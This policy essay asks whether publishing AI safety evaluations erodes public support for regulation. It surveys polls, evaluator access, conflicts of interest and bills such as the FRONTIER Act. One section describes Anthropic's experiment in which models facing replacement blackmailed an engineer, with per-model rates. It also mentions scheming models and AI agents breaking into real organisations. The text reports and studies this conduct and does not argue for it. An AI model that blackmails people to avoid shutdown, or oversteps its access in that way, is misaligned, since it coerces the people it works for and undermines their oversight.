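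Certificates and labels have had less consistent effects. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews earlier work in which labels on AI did not affect trust, and research on online shops in which a seal of approval increased it. One proposed explanation is that a label increases trust in a system only when that trust is below some threshold. If so, naming an outside evaluator would increase trust most for developers with a poor reputation.

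An unfavourable disclosure can lower trust, but perhaps only slightly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some first saw a warning about the flattery or its effects. The warnings reduced trust in the system's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but did little to make people less susceptible to its advice. A label that only identified the system as AI had no significant effect on how people saw it. Flattery is a much milder flaw than an ability to help with weapons, so a system card that reported such an ability might lower trust more. But these participants had the warning in front of them while they used the chatbot, and hardly anybody reads a system card while using the product.

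Even if published tests make people trust AI companies more, that trust may not make them want regulation less. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. People who trusted technology firms more were not significantly less supportive of regulating AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI was riskier and among those who knew more about it. A test report that improves a company's image might therefore have little effect on support for regulation, while one that makes AI seem less dangerous could reduce it. These are correlations, so they can't show whether support would change if a report changed someone's trust in companies or sense of the risk.

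In an experiment within the same survey, people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first. The preference for government authority over self-regulation by companies was only about a quarter as large, and for AI in the workplace people had no clear preference between the two. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People strongly want safety to come first, but many seem not to mind much who enforces it, so a voluntary scheme that looked strict enough could satisfy some of them.

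*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to the right design, though on a different subject. Participants imagined that they worked for a company and believed its largest AI model had developed subjective experience. Some learned that there were safeguards against the model suffering, some learned that there were none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards. They then rated their support for the project. Researchers could adapt this design to safety tests by replacing the information about safeguards with a real test result and asking about support for a law instead of the project.

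An experiment like that would need roughly 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change, if answers varied as much as they did in the Walmart experiment, where one standard deviation was about 21 points out of 100. It would also help to ask whether participants would sign a petition or contact a representative, because pressure on lawmakers depends on what people do as well as on what they tell a pollster.

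### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that most Americans supported regulating AI. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found in March 2025 that 62% of American voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules even if that meant greater risk. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 80% of 1,690 American adults would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

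The 62% and 80% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that support rose. Agreeing with the first meant accepting less innovation. The second mentioned no tradeoff and described a system already found to be risky, so it's not surprising that more people agreed.

Two polls for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, are easier to compare. In the earlier one, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% supported mandatory safety measures and approval before deployment, and 7% preferred no regulation. By June 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording also changed between these polls, so a difference of a few points means very little. No pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about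 regulating AI across the two years, so the safest conclusion is that support was high throughout.

In Gallup surveys, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025. The rise is consistent with voluntary safety work reassuring people, but the question covers businesses of every kind, and many people started using AI at work over the same period and found it useful, which could also have raised trust. More than two-thirds of Americans still had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025.

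AI developers' promises don't seem to have earned the public's trust. After leading companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported that most Americans supported the commitments, but many still didn't trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. In Verasight's 2026 poll, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* adds that Americans trusted the government twice as much as they trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

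Even a perfect series of polls couldn't isolate the effect of published tests. Between March 2025 and June 2026, AI models became much more capable, more people used them, and politicians argued about them more often. Verasight ran its poll on 18 and 19 June, less than a week after the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so the idea of blocking a risky system was already in the news. Comparing people who read system cards with people who don't wouldn't help much either, because anyone who reads a 200-page safety report probably had strong opinions about AI beforehand.

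The polls do show that many people see tests as part of regulation rather than as a replacement for it. The government can't block a system "found to pose a risk" unless somebody has tested it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These margins are far wider than the one in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, perhaps because poll respondents answered directly about who should be in charge, while participants in the experiment had to weigh that against other features of a proposal.

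### From pollution to AI

In a voluntary environmental programme, a company usually promises to do less harm. If it keeps its promise, it may be sensible for people to want a law a little less. A safety test measures a danger, but the risk falls only if the developer acts on the result. A single careless developer could also cause a catastrophe, whereas one company that keeps using an insecticide doesn't undo the others' progress. Losing public support for regulation because of voluntary efforts would therefore be a more serious mistake with AI, even if it were no more common.

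Unlike Walmart's material, which described what the company was doing for bees, safety tests can also give the public bad news. Anthropic's system cards, for example, report that a model may be able to help a novice make a known weapon. Publishing such results affects all the beliefs that Kim and colleagues think can change support for a law. The company's safeguards might make a law seem less necessary, while the finding makes the problem seem more serious. A working test might make a law seem more feasible, and a company that publishes an unflattering result might gain credibility, which it could use to argue for or against regulation.

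An average could easily hide these effects. Suppose 80% of the people who hear about a model's tests see only a cheerful launch announcement, and their support for a law falls by two points. The other 20% hear the alarming finding, and their support rises by eight. These effects cancel out (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8), so an experiment that showed people coverage in these proportions would find no average change in support. But a company could still reduce support for a law by making its announcements slightly more cheerful.

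AI testing is also newer to most people than plastic waste, so opinions about it may be easier to change. Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids, a little-known group of insecticides, partly for that reason, and still found only small effects. This makes a very large effect for AI less likely but doesn't rule one out, because AI is in the news far more than neonicotinoids and people may hear the same reassuring message many times. Each of these experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a short text.

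If the finding about industry-wide participation also applies to AI, one developer's system card should do little to reduce support for regulation. A joint promise such as the accord of 29 September would be more likely to reduce it, because most of the leading American developers signed the accord. People who hear that all the big companies have agreed to independent checks may see less need for a law requiring the remaining companies to do the same. Nobody has yet tested this on the accord, but an experiment could tell some people that one company had made the promise and others that six had.

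Crowding out may also depend on how strict the proposed law is. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes made people less interested in much tougher regulation, and the AI Policy Institute's poll found something broadly similar. In that poll, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre built without any AI-specific rules. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. Because those safeguards were mandatory, the poll doesn't show that voluntary tests would have the same effect. But it suggests that many people who say they want a ban would settle for less if they thought the alternative was adequate. That should worry campaigners for a halt to AI development more than it worries people who want mandatory testing.

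## Do alarming results lose their force when nothing follows?

The experiments on voluntary programmes mostly tested whether good news calms people. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries more about alarming results. He argues in "The AI Eval Political Economy" that if evaluators keep publishing them and developers keep releasing the models anyway, everyone gets used to not reacting.

The essay is undated. Leicht's website lists it under its original title, *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, above a post about Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, and a copy was online by late January 2025. Leicht therefore made his prediction months before Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which is a good case to test it on.

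### From alarm to indifference

Leicht describes a sequence in which evaluators find that a new model can do something frightening, journalists report it, and the developer releases the model on schedule. No law stops the release (when Leicht wrote, no country required a model to pass a particular test), and the evaluators usually haven't said whether it should go ahead. When no disaster follows, a sceptic can respond to the next warning by saying that evaluators sounded just as worried last time. Leicht's example is OpenAI's o1. If o1 did no substantial damage, he expected opponents of regulation to cite it as a reason to give evaluators little weight. He thinks this comparison between old and new warnings is false but hard to rebut in a debate.

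He also criticizes the evaluators. If their results show that today's models are seriously dangerous, which he doesn't believe, the releases are a scandal and evaluators should be demanding a halt. If the results only show where the technology is heading, the releases are acceptable, but the coverage is overblown and uses up credibility that evaluators will need later. He concludes that more testing could even make things worse as long as nothing depends on the results.

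A reassured voter thinks somebody has dealt with the danger. A voter who has heard too many warnings was alarmed at first, but has since either decided there wasn't much danger or stopped paying attention. Neither presses for a law. Publishing more frightening results should make people less complacent, but if nothing follows, it will also make them tire of warnings sooner.

It is rational to trust an evaluator's warnings somewhat less when no disaster follows. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the warnings mean anything, and that if they do, each model warned about has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster (these figures are invented). After five such models and no disaster, you should lower the 50% to about 37%. If the chance of disaster were only 1% per model, you should lower it only to about 49%. A year or two without a disaster is therefore weak evidence against warnings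 of rare disasters, and anybody who ignores such warnings after five models is overreacting. The evidence is weaker still if the developer added safeguards because of the warning, since the safeguards may be why nothing happened.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic described the experiment in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Its testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't.

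Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published that June, extended the experiment to 16 models from several developers. In one version, the researchers told each model to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company adopting a more global outlook. In another, they gave the model no goal and left only the threat of replacement. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with only a threat of replacement |
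|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model attempted blackmail.

Anthropic disclosed how it got these numbers. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They added hints that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable, so that blackmail would look like the only option. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly tended to choose ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic also warned that it had put the important clues close together, which may have made the models more likely to use them. It knew of no such behaviour in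 real use, and wrote that its research "in no way suggested" that models blackmail people spontaneously.

### Rabbit or duck

Leicht had predicted that people would read results like these in opposite ways. He calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. People who already worried about a behaviour notice that the model did it, while those who weren't worried focus on the conditions and reply that the result is unsurprising because somebody set the model up to do it.

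A good deal of evidence supports the worried reading. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and they did it only when they faced a threat or a conflict. Most of the other companies' models did it too, although the researchers had tuned the prompts only on Claude. An explicit instruction not to use people's personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high.

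However, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero when the researchers took away its goal. A rate that changes that much with the set-up reflects the scenario as well as the model.

One sceptical explanation is that the models were playing a part in an obvious story. Anthropic tested this to some extent by asking Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. Over 500 runs, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real (21.4% of runs), but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test (64.8% of runs). A model merely playing along should have attempted blackmail more often when it stated that it was in a test. But Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this result doesn't rule out the sceptical explanation.

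Some of the criticism came from people who test models themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They thought the earlier researchers had attributed too many human traits to their subjects and relied too much on anecdote, and that AI researchers should learn from this. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post written the day Anthropic's June study came out, defends artificial tests. Anthropic says it was deliberately looking for failures before they could happen in real life.

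The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that the safety training of 2025 didn't reliably stop models from harming someone when harm looked like the only way to reach a goal. We can't tell from it how often a model working as an office assistant would do this.

Leicht hoped that evaluators could avoid the argument by testing what models tend to do instead of what they can do. But the blackmail experiment already tested behaviour without asking the model to misbehave, and people still raised the objection. More ordinary scenarios would probably help more, but they would also produce fewer headlines. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most of the coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had repeatedly tried to make the model commit blackmail.

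### "You shouldn't be worried"

The finding reached Congress within about a month. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025 about competition with China, Representative Neal Dunn described the experiment to Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. Dunn found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked Clark whether he should be worried and, if not, why not.

The transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025) records Clark answering "You shouldn't be worried", because AI companies do this research, publish it openly and increasingly work on it with the government. He added that Americans wouldn't find out about the same behaviour in Chinese models. This is close to a pure case of the reassurance argument, since Clark offered the publication of an alarming result as the reason not to be alarmed.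 Dunn wasn't especially reassured, and said "I am not sure I feel a lot better" after a further exchange about models that hide their behaviour until something triggers it.

At the same hearing, another witness, Mark Beall, said people might be getting "a little numb" to headlines about the AI race with China. Representative Dusty Johnson later recalled this as a remark about the dangers of AI, and his was the hearing's only comment about people growing numb to those dangers. He thought it might be true, but added that what members had just heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them.

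Alarm over a test evidently didn't commit Congress to any action. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the lawmakers as showing an awareness of the risks that would have been unthinkable months earlier, but it also noted that Congress seemed poised to pursue a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate struck out the moratorium the following week.

Campaigners, including ControlAI, have also used the blackmail finding. Holly Elmore, who campaigns on AI risk, doubts that such findings achieve much by themselves. In *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she recalls that people once believed test results would shock lawmakers into action. She now thinks the public knows too little about AI for any scientific result to take the place of advocacy, and that results have to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied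 that, apart from advocacy, experts need tests to understand what is going on.

### Are frightening results a form of advertising?

Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, thought the blackmail story got Anthropic exactly the "breathless coverage" it wanted, about how smart its systems are and how they might be just a little dangerous. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* takes his remark from Andrew Deck of the Nieman Journalism Lab, who noted that some critics call Anthropic's safety disclosures "spin". Leicht's criticism is milder. Developers choose which results to feature in their system cards and which evaluators get access, and he thinks a finding that a model can scheme and plan helps a company that claims to be close to human-level AI.

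In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that suit it, at the expense of start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fears about AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports.

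There is some evidence of a commercial motive. At the House hearing, Clark said that airbags and seat belts had helped the car market grow, and that safety could do the same for American AI. Anthropic also stood to gain from comparison with its rivals. Fortune (2025) pointed out that it released Opus 4 with a full safety report when Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing ones. These are reasons for a company to look careful, but they are less obvious reasons for it to announce that its model blackmails people while selling that model to businesses that will let it read their email.

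The charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess. Anthropic has to comply with laws such as SB 53, while most start-ups don't. A large fixed cost of compliance could still discourage newcomers who want to compete at Anthropic's level. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has reasons to prefer light rules.

Companies have also disclosed things that hurt them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. House members called for a full investigation of "Anthropic's culpability" in the *Oversight Letter to Anthropic Regarding Security Incidents*, from the Office of Rep. Casar. CFO Dive notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced in June that they had filed to go public, which is a bad time to invite an investigation. Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the company's warnings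 had already made it one. Advertising alone doesn't explain this pattern of disclosure very well, though a cynic could answer that the earliest break-in dated from April, and that Anthropic came forward only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, when the news might have come out anyway.

A result can benefit the company that publishes it and still be true. Anthropic released the code for the blackmail experiment, so anyone who suspects a publicity stunt can rerun the experiment.

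Evaluators face a similar suspicion. Leicht points out that many of them share funders with the supposedly independent groups that campaign for mandatory testing, which makes them easy for opponents to attack. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047 while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost some support because of it.

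### What has happened since

AllMind's *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports Sacks's complaints that Anthropic engineered the result through more than 200 rounds of prompts, and that nobody has seen the behaviour in real use. Leicht had expected sceptics to make the second argument about o1. It has since become weaker as a general defence of AI models, because the break-ins of 2026, though not blackmail, were harmful acts that nobody had asked for, carried out against real organisations.

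Leicht's larger prediction, that warnings would stop having an effect, looks wrong for Congress so far. On 23 July 2026 a Democrat, Ted Lieu, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, ties the bill to OpenAI's admission about its agents. Moran had asked about AI systems that do AI research at the hearing on 25 June 2025, and a year of further warnings hadn't made him indifferent. In August, House members asked the Speaker for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI about his planned investigation. Even a test finding could still get a reaction, since Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* credits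 the news about Mythos with alerting a Congress that had paid little attention to AI since 2024.

None of this quite refutes Leicht, because he was talking about results with no consequences, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos and OpenAI's agents had harmed another company. Results that led to nothing visible, such as Anthropic's repeated verdict on biological weapons in 2026, got much less attention. Leicht would predict this, but we would expect the same if Congress had never heard a warning before, because lawmakers give incidents more weight than scores anyway. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare people who had heard similar warnings that were followed by action with people who had heard ones that weren't, and nobody seems to have done this.

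Developers have also started to react to their tests more than they did when Leicht wrote, as OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models show. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic says it has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and describes other worrying behaviour found in a broader search of simulated workplaces. The broader search is probably more informative by now, because the blackmail scenario is famous and newer models are good at recognising tests.

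Binding federal law hasn't followed. In August 2026 The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* reported that lawmakers' proposals had not moved forward, and that Trump thought they would regulate the industry "out of business". In September IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of legislation before the November election might be remote. If Leicht is right about the mechanism, it should apply to incidents as well, and a Congress that holds hearings after every break-in but passes nothing will eventually find break-ins less shocking.

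### A recommendation with every test

As a remedy, Leicht proposes that each evaluation end in a visible recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether the result concerns the model itself or only where the technology is heading. A neutral body, rather than the evaluators, could combine several results and write the recommendation. Outsiders could then check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

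Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other model Apollo had studied. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised against deploying that version inside or outside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice, and the finding reached the public in a way that caveats rarely do. Axios, in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and Fortune both reported it the day after the launch.

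But Anthropic didn't release the version that Apollo had tested. It blamed most of the problem on the early model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and said it had since reduced this. It also objected that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Nobody repeated the tests on the final model, and Anthropic relied on its own audit to conclude that it behaved about as well as other models. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, who liked the card overall, found it strange that Anthropic didn't bring Apollo back for the final model after receiving that advice. Because the released version was different, Opus 4's record after release can't show whether Apollo's warning was right. Advice about an early version is useful to the developer, but the public needs a recommendation about the model that is actually released.

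Developers have begun to give their own overall verdicts. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) argues that its models from summer 2025 don't pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. This verdict is clearer than a table of scores, but it comes from the company selling the models.

A recommendation also requires somebody to decide how much risk is acceptable, and checking it afterwards is harder than Leicht suggests. Suppose an evaluator advises against release whenever a model has a 5% chance of causing severe harm, and always estimates that chance correctly. If developers ignore the advice, 19 of every 20 models it objects to will cause no severe harm, and the evaluator will look alarmist. It could publish the probability along with the advice, but outsiders would still need dozens of cases to distinguish it from an evaluator that made its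 numbers up.

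## What rules would make testing more useful and less falsely reassuring?

Leicht proposes that evaluators end every test with a recommendation. The conditions they work in would limit how good that recommendation could be, and it would matter only if somebody had to respond to it. Developers currently set most of those conditions, including which outsiders see a model, how long they get and what they may look at. Developers also decide what to do about the findings. Several new laws and bills take some of these decisions away from developers, but fewer than their titles suggest.

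### Four business days

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests but still got only four days, NPR reports. Outsiders know this because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, including disclosure of access and conflicts of interest. AEF-1's drafters consider at least 20 business days often necessary for a substantially new system. SecureBio had six calendar days with Astra, down from the eight it reported having with the less capable GPT-5.5 in April.

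Other evaluators have had similar experiences. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the access periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days in 2024 and spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. (miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries, and many developers disclose no period at all.)

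Testers can run a virology quiz in hours, so a short visit has little effect on the score. Elicitation, or finding out the most a model can do, suffers more because testers need time to build tools for the model, let it attempt long tasks several times, and check whether an odd result came from the model or from a broken test. To use invented figures, suppose four days of work would catch 40% of dangerous models and 20 days would catch 80%. If one new model in ten is dangerous, a model that passes the short test still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 2% for one that passes the long test, yet a developer can describe both as independent testing in a launch announcement.

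Models that recognise tests make testers' shortage of time worse. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, the experiments Apollo needed would have taken significant time to develop.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change this.

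A mandatory 20 business days for outside evaluation might not delay releases much. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and released it on 3 September. That is 20 business days, counting both dates, so an outside evaluator could have had the full period without delaying the launch. But OpenAI was presumably still changing the model, and a finding about an early version may not apply to the one that customers get. The rule should therefore also specify which version the evaluator receives, and require a shorter repeat test if the developer changes it substantially afterwards.

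### What evaluators may look at

SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training, to see what the models could do for someone who got round the safeguards. The European Union's code of practice goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activations. They must also share information such as relevant training data and past test results. This access would help evaluators with models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

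Developers object that each outsider given an unguarded model could leak or misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as a supplement to a company's own, which leaves the company to decide what is appropriate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the security risk as serious but recommends that it not delay safety-critical evaluations. It proposes shared names for levels of access, from "black-box", where evaluators can only send prompts and read answers, to "white-box", where they can examine the model's internals. Shared names would also let readers of an evaluation see at once if the evaluator had only the weakest access.

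Evaluators also need to keep their access after they annoy the developer, which a voluntary system doesn't guarantee. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to permanent outside evaluators. The paper accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith. But if a developer can choose its evaluators for each model, outsiders can't tell whether it left one out because of a scheduling problem or to avoid an unwelcome result.

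### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

METR is unusually open about its ties to AI companies. It said in one report that working with unreleased models and using AI products without paying for all the computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Apart from this computing power, it takes no money from the companies or their employees. It works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff.

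Accenture's position is more awkward. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consultancy, would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release acknowledged a possible conflict. An Accenture evaluator who reported a serious problem would make it harder for colleagues to recommend those tools to clients.

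Defenders of these arrangements reply that experts are too scarce to exclude those with past ties to the people they assess. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means their careers have crossed with those people's. Banning anyone with a past connection could leave the testing to people who don't know how to do it. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, noted that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models, which would widen the pool somewhat.

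The reply works better for METR than for Accenture. People in a small field will know one another, and the best available remedy may be to disclose the friendships and keep the closest friends off the project. A second contract with the same company is a business decision, and a law could make the evaluator choose between the two contracts.

Evaluators who charge fees usually promise that the fee won't depend on the result. SecureBio works this way, and two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, would require it. This stops developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator who expects to be hired again still has a reason to please them.

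The power to choose an evaluator can matter more than the fee. Suppose five equally competent evaluators each have a 20% chance of approving a company whose protections are inadequate (these figures are invented too). If an official assigns one at random, the company has a 20% chance of approval. If the company can sound out all five and hire the most favourable, and their judgements are independent, that chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even if none of the evaluators is corrupt.

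The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers choose their own verifiers. To limit the harm this could do, the largest developers would have to choose from organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report the problems they find.

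The same bill shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence and clients for years. A stronger rule would have developers pay into a common fund and let an official assign the verifier.

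### What the laws and bills require

California's transparency law, SB 53, is already in force. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The State Senate's text of New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing the rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the legal news service Mondaq reported in April. Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

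These laws make it illegal for a developer to break the promises in its published framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model after a certain test result, releasing it anyway could break the law. But the developer writes the framework, so a cautious company may take on stricter legal duties than a careless one.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena says its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under Article 93 of the act, those measures can include restricting a model's sale or withdrawing it from the market. The act doesn't require outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice must arrange it unless they have already shown that the model is about as safe as an existing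 one or can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become important if evaluators remain scarce. According to the code, as quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

Congress has two bills before it. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The American AI Security Act followed on 10 November. Anthropic's draft bill has circulated among lawmakers, but nobody had introduced it when CNA described it in October.

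| Law or bill | Status in November 2026 | Who tests or checks | Is outside testing compulsory? | Can a result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer; state can check its claims | No | Only if the developer's own framework rules out the release |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Developer | No | Only if the developer's own framework rules out the release |
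| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Developer | None reported | Only if the developer's own framework rules out the release |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developer; AI Office can run its own tests | Only for signatories of the code, with exceptions | Yes, the Commission can seek a restriction or withdrawal |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal, in committee | Developer, and an auditor or licensed verifier it hires | Outside audits for large developers, continuing assessment for the largest | Only by emergency order, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
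| American AI Security Act | Proposal, in committee | National Security Agency | Yes, by the government | Yes, usually until the developer follows the agency's recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Developer, and registered evaluators it may pay | Yes | Only by court order, for an imminent risk |

A bill on the New York State Senate's website would add third-party verification to the state's rules. It defines the verifier as someone the developer hires to check whether the developer follows its own framework.

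Checking whether a company followed its own framework is a much weaker test than checking whether the framework is any good. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are adequate. That assessment would also cover models the company uses internally, so it wouldn't depend on a launch date.

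Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change. This is a strong argument, given how quickly models have learned to recognise tests. Under his approach, Congress would also let verifiers and the officials who license them decide much of what the standard is in practice.

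### After a bad result

If a verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act finds a serious gap in a developer's protections, it sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier has another seven to state in writing whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

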